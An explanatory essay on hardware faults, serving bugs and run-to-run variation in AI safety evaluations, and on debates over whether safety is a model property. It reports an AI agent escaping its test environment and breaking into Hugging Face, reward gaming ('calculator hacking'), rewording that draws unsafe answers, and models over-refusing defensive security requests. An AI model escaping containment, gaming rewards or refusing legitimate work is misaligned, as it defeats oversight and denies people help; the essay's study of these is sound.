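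$$\text{share of faulty devices} \times \text{error rate on a faulty device}$$

At Meta's figure of one faulty device in a thousand, one computation in a thousand is wrong if the faulty device fails every time. The share falls to one in 100 billion if the device fails once in 100 million times, like the rarest fault at ByteDance. Meta's figure alone therefore barely narrows down the risk of error in a single answer. It also has no time period, which matters for faults that develop with age.

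The share of devices that are faulty is more useful for judging a group of machines. A large model may run on eight GPUs. If one GPU in 1,000 is faulty and faults are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight is faulty is 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8%. At the same rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 faulty ones on average.

Zheng and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed about every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of the failures. That is about one incident of silent corruption every eight days, or one per 3.2 million GPU-hours. Google reports one every one to two weeks in its own clusters. These figures include only faults that engineers noticed and traced to the hardware, so the true rates are probably higher.

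During inference, a single faulty device can affect thousands of users, and Meta warns that corrupted values can bypass rules on privacy and integrity. One of Meta's tools tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and a faster one runs short tests alongside normal work. A third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for suspicious program errors without running tests. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms test-based methods by 41%, but in ByteDance's comparison it found only 17.5% of the defective GPUs. Meta's figure covers many kinds of hardware and software, so it may be a poor guide to the tool's performance on GPUs.

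### What happens when researchers insert faults

Natural faults are too rare to study in large numbers, so researchers create faults deliberately. For *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped random bits in the registers of an A100 while it ran one of six small language models, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion weights. They ran each model 4,000 times, flipping one to eight bits per run, and called a run abnormal if it crashed or if even one token changed.

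With one flip, 21.7% of runs were abnormal on average, and with eight flips, 85.6% were. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight flips would make 1 − (1 − 0.217)^8, or 85.9%, of runs abnormal. This is close to the observed figure, so the increase is no sign that faults make each other worse.

Most of the abnormal runs were crashes. A flipped bit in a memory address often makes the program try to access memory it may not use, and the hardware then stops the program. Silent errors rose much more slowly with the number of flips, partly because many runs crashed before they could produce a wrong answer. In a separate series of 3,000 single-flip runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors, which is about 1% of runs if the 200 is a total for all six models.

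The frequency of silent errors depended heavily on which bit was flipped. An FP32 number stores its scale in eight bits, and flipping the most significant of these can multiply the number by 2^128. In one run, such a flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. Flips at this position caused silent errors in up to about 24% of runs, compared with around 1% or less for most other positions.

Larger models often gave the right answer despite a fault. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models with 4 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 13 sets of problems. Average accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on maths and programming. These losses are much smaller than 21.7%, but the two studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues changed only intermediate results and weights, which rarely causes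 the address errors behind many of the crashes. They also did not count a changed word against a model if its final answer was still correct.

It also mattered when a fault occurred. In multiple-choice tests, the first token is usually the answer, so faults while the model generated that token did the most harm, and faults at later steps had almost no effect. Faults in the last three or four layers did slightly more damage than faults in earlier layers, because fewer operations remained that could dampen the error.

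Flipping a single bit simulates a particle strike fairly well but a hardware defect poorly. Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used more than three million hours of simulator time to simulate the logic gates of a data-centre GPU with one point at a time stuck at 0 or 1. About half of the corrupted values became zero, and another 48% were wrong but looked like ordinary numbers. Only 1% were infinity or "not a number", the values that software most easily detects. When bit flips did not produce one of these special values, fewer than 40% of cases involved just one bit. The bits that set a number's scale were the least likely to change, so the most damaging flips in Chai and colleagues' experiment may be uncommon on defective chips.

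A few flipped bits in a model's weights can cause errors that are hard for a reader to notice. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped between one in a trillion and one in ten thousand of the bits in models' weights. At the lowest fractions, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the fraction rose, some answers mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually the answers became gibberish. In programming tasks, all corrupted answers were gibberish once the fraction exceeded one in a billion, which is 128 flipped bits in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights.

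All these experiments show sensitivity, meaning how likely harm is once a fault has occurred. They cannot show how often faults occur, because the experimenter causes every one. The two quantities combine as follows:

$$P(\text{abnormal result}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{abnormal result} \mid \text{fault})$$

If a single bit flipped in one request out of a billion, and 21.7% of such flips caused an abnormal result, about one request in 4.6 billion would give an abnormal result, and most of those results would be crashes. The rate of bit flips has to be measured on fleets of real machines, and little public data on it exists for inference.

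### When the serving software is at fault

Software faults on healthy chips can affect far more answers. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the problems entirely to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic made it worse on August 29, and it affected 16% of requests at its peak, during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the bug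 affected some users much more than others.

The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third involved the step that picks the next token. Claude's decoder considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 99%. Finding them is slow when the scores are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that was supposed to, at worst, miss very unlikely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out even the most probable token.

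In the refund example at temperature 1, losing "look up order" would spread its 63.7% probability across the other three tokens, raising the chance of "escalate case" from 20% to about 56%. Greedy decoding would then choose "escalate case" every time, despite the wide decision margin.

Anthropic exposed this bug when it tried to fix a rounding problem. In December 2024, it noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Some operations ran in BF16 and others in FP32, so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, which also happened to hide the compiler bug. In late August 2025, they corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, and the bug began to affect answers.

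The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before and after and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and removed the change from Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but removed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of speed.

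Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation.

The comparison that exposes a defective GPU would not necessarily expose a bug like the third one, because two healthy chips that run the same wrongly compiled program on the same batch can produce identical wrong outputs. Anthropic's engineers isolated the error in a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

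## What variation between runs does to safety tests

Sampling and rounding also affect the tests developers use to judge whether a model is safe. A typical test sends the model several hundred harmful requests and counts how many it answers instead of refusing. Most tests send each request only once. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that test suites and the language models that grade answers in them rely on greedy decoding to give the same output every time, which it often doesn't.

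If a model refuses a request on Monday and answers it on Tuesday, the decoder may have drawn different random numbers, or the server may have added numbers in a different order and changed which of two nearly tied tokens scored higher. The input may also have changed because someone reworded the request or the software inserted different text, as the Llama template did with the date. A grader can also give a different verdict on an unchanged answer.

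### Rounding

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the effect of rounding by sending the same prompts in different batches with greedy decoding. In three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, automatic scoring showed a changed verdict in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning cases. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misclassified. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, so most of the gap that had suggested batching disturbs refusals in particular came from scoring errors.

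In a larger set of 15 models, scored only automatically, rates ranged from 0 to 2.39%. Safety verdicts changed about as often as the others, and changes from answering to refusing were twice as common as the reverse.

Kadadekar then reran 55 of the suspected cases on one H100. Standard vLLM produced 22 changed verdicts, but no verdicts or text changed in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, so the order of additions very probably caused the 22 changes.

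### Sampling

For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label differed between at least two of the five seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
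|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Greedy decoding does not use the seed, so the flips at temperature 0 come from rounding or from the grader. They are far more common than Kadadekar's 0.16%, partly because Larsen also counted shifts between refusal and partial help. The grader itself sampled at temperature 1. It gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers, and on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama.

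The flips were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted material had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clearer guidance on self-harm.

Five seeds can show that a borderline request is unstable, but they usually miss an answer that appears once in a thousand runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) therefore sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

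These figures depend heavily on the grader. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that checking a single greedy answer can miss harmful ones.

### Wording

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) most directly compare rewording a request with simply repeating it, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They tested five commercial models on all of them at temperature 0.

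No single form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to a smaller share of each reworded set. But it failed on different requests in different forms, so 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form. Across the five models, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in another. The opposite error was about as common in a separate set of harmless requests, where 6% to 18% got an answer in the original form but a refusal in another.

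Zhou and colleagues also repeated the original requests five times on two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording, but repeating the requests produced no new unsafe answers from either model. Rewording the requests produced new unsafe answers for 6.2% of requests to DeepSeek-V3 and 9.2% to GPT-4o-mini.

Rounding could still change a verdict occasionally, even though it changed none of the 370. At Kadadekar's rate of 0.16%, a set of 370 requests would show no change more than half the time. Rewording can also change what a request means. The grader judged that 92% to 94% of the translated and mixed versions kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Leaving out the requests whose meaning had changed lowered Gemini's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

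### Comparing the sources

| Source of variation | Measurement | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Kadadekar, verdicts changed by batching, after manual review | 0.16% |
| Rounding | Zhou and colleagues, new unsafe answers in five repeats | 0 of 370 |
| Rounding and grader | Larsen, changed labels at temperature 0 | 4.9% to 12.0% |
| Sampling, rounding and grader | Larsen, changed labels at temperature 1 | 12.6% to 23.6% |
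| Wording | Zhou and colleagues, new unsafe answers in four rewordings | 5.4% to 13.0% |

The rows measure different things, so their figures can be safely compared only within one study. In Larsen's tests, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of unstable prompts by 6 to 19 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a prompt affected results much more than repeating it. Rounding therefore appears to be the smallest of the three sources of variation, but no study here compares sampling with wording on the same scale. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a prompt can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the wording largely determines how often sampling will produce one.

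The choice of grader can matter as much as any of these. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models grade 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, while the grader's prompt wording and temperature had almost no effect on their own. This does not contradict the findings on rewording, because Messing kept the answers fixed and changed the wording and temperature only for the grader.

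Grading instructions can still change the results a great deal when there is only one grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the instructions to one grader. Averaging over several graders may hide this effect. In Messing's analysis, particular combinations of wording and grader accounted for another 12.4% of the variance, so a phrase that makes one grader stricter may make another more lenient, and these effects can cancel out in the average.

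### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs once per million prompts. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts misses it is

$$(1-0.000001)^{1000} \approx 0.999$$

or 99.9%. To find out what a test without failures does rule out, one can look for the rate $p$ at which such a result would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 0.003$. A clean test of 1,000 prompts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For $n$ prompts the limit is about $3/n$.

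Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day. At one billion, the one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day:

| Prompts tested without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Daily cases at that rate | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 | 90% |
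| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Its "once per million" could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the behaviour on each run, or that one prompt in a million triggers it every time. A tester can find the behaviour in the first case by running the same prompts with more seeds, but needs new prompts in the second.

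### Forecasting rare behaviour

Angell and colleagues use small tests to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They alter the model's internal activations to make such answers more common, then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate is then 100 × (1/2,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one harmful one. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial model.

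In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest among many more. For each prompt they estimate $p$, the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert this into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The riskiest prompt's score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a $10^{-6}$ probability of getting an unsafe answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test can therefore reveal a risk of failures in wider use even if every answer in it was safe.

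Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. But they drew both sets from the same source, and their method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Each forecast also rests on only the ten riskiest queries, so an unusual sample can distort it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by using real conversations. The team, from OpenAI, took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates after release.

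Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently.

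They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. If a model gave a billion answers a day, a behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 30,000 times a day.

### The argument against a single repeatable answer

*Stochastic CHAOS*, posted in January 2026, argues that deterministic inference makes models look safer than they are. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, and greedy decoding shows only one. If a harmful answer has probability $q$ on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ runs is

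$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each run has a probability $q$ = 1% of producing a harmful answer, sixteen runs produce at least one about 15% of the time. Repeated tests with greedy decoding can still find no harmful answers to the same prompt, even though a user who presses "regenerate" gets a newly sampled answer each time.

The arithmetic is correct, and the 10,000-sample experiment supports its conclusion. The paper's own numbers are weaker evidence. Its main safety table shows Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate rising from 6% with greedy decoding to 32% with eight samples, but the caption attributes the results to "our simulations".

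The argument is also a stronger objection to greedy tests than to exact repetition. A server can sample at temperature 1 and still be deterministic, because Hydari and Iqbal's proof applies to any draw from a recorded random state. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to explore many outcomes but can repeat any run from its seed. Variation caused by rounding would be a poor substitute for sampling. If an answer depends on a token with a 1% probability and the most likely token has a 99% probability, the gap in log-probability is 4.6 nats, more than 70 times the typical shift between chips in BF16.

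### Why auditors need replay

*Stochastic CHAOS* grants that bit-for-bit reproducibility is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits. Someone investigating an incident wants to know what happened in one particular run, which an average over other runs cannot show.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examines what such a replay requires when a model uses tools. In one synthetic task, agents investigated faulty financial data and then had to repair it, escalate it to a human or quarantine it. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 ran each case three times. It recorded the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that alerts a human, a difference that an auditor who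 compared only the decisions would have missed.

The percentage of cases in which repeated runs all agree depends on the number of runs. If an agent independently makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), and eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

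Khatchadourian distinguishes a *live rerun*, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a *controlled replay*, in which it receives recorded or frozen responses. A live rerun may differ from the original run because a database has changed since the incident. A controlled replay avoids this, but it needs a rule for what to do if the agent makes a tool call that it did not make the first time. Investigators also have to preserve the prompt, the tool definitions, the settings and the program that turns the model's text into an action, because a random seed does not fix any of them.

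Khatchadourian's logs can mislead in two ways. They listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests had not set one. Also, when the program could not find a valid decision in an agent's output, it filled in a default decision ("quarantine" in the data task) without marking it as a default. Some of the agreement between runs may therefore have come from these defaults.

### Varying the seeds and recording them

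Testers can find rare answers and also reproduce them by using many seeds and recording each run. A tester could run every prompt with a hundred seeds and save the exact input tokens, the seed, the software configuration and any tool responses for each run. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 runs, an engineer without the seed would need about 10,000 more runs on average to see it again. With the complete record and a server whose logits repeat exactly, the engineer needs only one. The engineer can then change one thing at a time, such as a sentence in the instructions, and see whether the harmful answer disappears.

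Exact repetition therefore makes a test more useful, but it does not show how a model will respond to an untried input. GPT-4o-mini gave no new unsafe answers when Zhou and colleagues repeated their requests, yet 9.2% of the requests got a safe answer in their original form and an unsafe one when reworded. On a perfectly deterministic server, each version would get the same answer every time, so someone who tested only the original would never see the unsafe answer.

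Testers cannot try every possible input. A billion tests a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10^18 inputs, a tiny fraction of all possible twenty-token texts. Testers therefore have to assume that a model will behave similarly on untested inputs, and that assumption can fail even for two wordings of the same request.

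## Arguments over whether consequences arise only in use

The second part of the claim is that consequences arise only once people embed a model in human or institutional systems. It can mean at least three things:

1. *Isolation:* a model with no causal path out of its computer has no effect outside it.
2. *Release:* a model does no harm until its developer deploys it to the public.
3. *Irrelevance:* a model's own properties do not matter to safety, because harm depends entirely on how people use it.

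Isolation is almost true by definition, but someone can accept it and still reject the other two.

### Isolation

Even an isolated computer affects its surroundings when it runs a model, because it uses electricity and gives off heat. But most worries about AI concern the effects of a model's outputs, and an output has no effects unless a person reads it or a program acts on it.

Engineers can also restrict a model's output without blocking it entirely. A blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, describes a hypothetical system that looks at pictures and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The post argues that it doesn't matter how intelligent the model inside is, because the system only lets it give one of these two answers. This is convincing for hot dogs. But a program that looks at medical scans and can output only "tumour" or "no tumour" is just as restricted, yet its mistakes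 could kill people, and how often it makes them depends on the model.

Isolation can also fail, and a more capable model can make failure more likely. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how an AI agent in an internal OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent that could not find or use the vulnerability would have stayed inside, so anyone who relies on isolation has to know what the model can do.

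### Release

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They describe a long chain of causes between a more capable model and its effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. They therefore advise concentrating more on deployment and worrying less about how fast capabilities grow.

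TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* repeated the sentence and applied it to Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release. It pointed out that Anthropic identified the dangers it described in its own controlled experiments, not by observing the model in real use.

The Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample because it happened during a test, not through any customer's use. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They kept their framework. They think known security methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the incidents support their expectation that "rogue" behaviour will become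 obvious while agents are still far from being able to do serious harm.

One could defend the claim that consequences arise only in use by counting the evaluation as internal deployment, but the claim would then be no reason to worry less about development.

### What the model doesn't know

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that whether an output does harm often depends on facts about the user and the setting that the model usually lacks. Without those facts, the model must either refuse many harmless requests or help with some harmful ones, so the main defences have to be outside the model. Against phishing, for example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message. This argument is narrower than the irrelevance reading that the essay's title suggests.

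Phishing is one of three main examples, along with biological weapons and disinformation. Most of the questions an attacker would ask about biological weapons concern synthetic biology in general, so only a model that refused all bioengineering requests would be certain not to help. A model that never wrote a falsehood could still aid disinformation by summarising true news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

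They developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that later gave their newsletter its name. It breaks a phishing attack into steps: scanning social media profiles, choosing targets, writing the messages and using stolen passwords to exploit accounts. They write that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, and that the harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's own program. This is quite plausible for the first three steps but goes too far for the last, since it's hard to think of many innocent reasons to exploit an account with a stolen password.

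There is good evidence that models refuse too much when they lack context. *Defensive Refusal Bias* studied 2,390 real requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They also refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems harder to attack, a clearly defensive task.

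Developers can reduce the problem by training models on whether the output is safe, instead of teaching them to comply or refuse according to what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) do this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A model trained this way can answer a question about biology in general terms and leave out the details that would help an attacker. The method works less well for phishing, because a persuasive email has no dangerous details to leave out.

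Another remedy is to give the model the facts it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor object that to judge a user's intent, a model would need extensive access to personal information. That would violate the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and would create new ways for private data to leak. Checking a single fact, such as whether a user works at a registered laboratory, would expose much less. But software outside the model could do that check, which fits their view that defences belong there.

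### The limits of the argument

The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, but Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument also applies, less strongly, to many other failures, such as bias, accidents and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). They say it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice.

The essay allows exceptions even for misuse. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. The essay originally also listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but dropped that example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot know whether the subject has consented. The correction clarifies that the exceptions cover content that is harmful in itself, which a model can refuse without further facts.

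Agents complicate the argument in a way that the phishing example does not show. If an attacker's program divides a task into innocent-looking pieces, the model's input does not reveal what they are for. An agent that plans an attack itself has to combine the pieces, so its plan contains the missing information. An attacker can still split the work among agents that have no information about one another. But when nobody is withholding information, as in a developer's own test, missing context is a poor explanation for what the agent does.

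Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of the essay's points but objects to its general rule. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or the setting, and that finding the right place takes judgement in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions are enough to prove this, since they want models to refuse certain requests. The remaining disagreement, which the "not" in their essay's title exaggerates, is mostly about how often the model is the right place to act.

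Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute confirms that they do not hold the irrelevance reading. They write that they are "not against model alignment", meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, and credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs. They still place the main defences outside the model, even against a model that acts contrary to its developer's wishes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control, meaning measures outside the model such as restricting what an agent can reach, is enough without alignment.

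After the 2026 incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that alignment was helpful but not sufficient and that further investment in control would probably achieve more. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling alignment one part of a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience. Their newsletter's overview page, *At a glance*, still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. They now defend an order of priorities, which can be right even if models differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

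### Safety as a property of whole systems

A much older argument for looking beyond the model comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that accidents can happen when no part has failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, restate this argument for AI. (AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.)

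They use three terms from the field. A *loss* is an outcome that people want to avoid, such as a death. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. Safety is *emergent*, meaning that it is fairly simple to describe for the whole system but awkward or impossible to describe for the separate parts, which include people and organisations as well as machines. Every part can meet its specification while the system reaches a hazardous state, so testing the parts cannot show that the system is safe.

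The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates how an accurate record of a subsystem's performance in one aircraft can be poor evidence of how it will perform in another. Boeing added a subsystem to the 737 MAX and argued to regulators that its successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

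Kroll and colleagues also discuss a healthcare model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill people were. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Even a perfect prediction of costs would have had this flaw. The harm depended on both the healthcare system and what the developers had built the model to predict, and they could have reduced it by having the model predict something else.

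That is why Leveson's argument doesn't support the irrelevance reading. Suppose an engineer tests an agent in a closed environment that may contain a security flaw:

| | Environment has no flaw | Environment has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cannot exploit the flaw** | Stays inside | Stays inside |
| **Agent can and does exploit it** | Stays inside | Escapes |

An escape requires both a flaw in the environment and an agent that can exploit it, so knowing about only one is not enough to predict whether the agent will escape. Changing either one prevents the escape. Kroll and colleagues likewise call model-level properties necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which also draws on Leveson, says more sharply that models "cannot be safe in isolation". Both claims are about what a model's properties can guarantee,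 and they leave open how much those properties contribute.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, and about future inventions, as distractions from real systems. Leveson's approach doesn't require rejecting these questions. Engineers use it to look for hazards before any loss has occurred, and routinely apply it to things they have not yet built. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies her methods to the kind of risk that Kroll and colleagues set aside. It treats organisations and their technology as a structure of controls and examines how those controls could fail. *Engineering a safer world risk modelling and safety*, a post on LessWrong, likewise describes losing control of AI as an unfolding process rather than a single decisive moment.

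Analyzing a whole system is difficult in practice because the system keeps changing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which stays unchanged after certification. If a company builds on another firm's language model and that firm updates it, even a careful analysis of the whole system becomes out of date, and the company has to find out what changed in the model.

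### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, name the two approaches without treating them as rivals. *Downstream* safety is the traditional engineering approach of assessing a product where people use it. In *upstream* safety, developers of large general models assess a model before anyone has settled on an application.

| | Downstream | Upstream |
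|---|---|---|
| **What analysts study** | A product in its setting | A general model |
| **How they find risks** | Trace possible harms to their causes | Measure capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks |
| **Main controls** | Backup parts of different designs, very reliable components | Testing and retraining, filters on inputs |
| **Main weakness** | Established methods cannot cope with such large models | Little attention to actual use |

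One example used to support the downstream view is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers need to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, and the most important control is a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach. A single safety assessment would therefore not cover both uses, even though the robot is the same.

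Engineers sometimes assess a part without knowing where it will be used, and a standard for cars calls such a part a "safety element out of context". One of the three authors had advised on such a case, a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the front wheels and the rear axle, or only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing a single design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so the same kind of assessment can only be partial.

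Partial knowledge of a model can still be useful downstream. Upstream researchers have found that models often do badly on data unlike their training data. That finding is too vague to act on by itself, but an engineer adapting a self-driving car from France to Germany can use it to ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs with the same meaning are the same size, so that the car detects them from the same distance. McDermid and colleagues propose a combined safety case, a structured argument in which evidence about the general model supports claims about a specialised model, which in turn support claims about the whole system.

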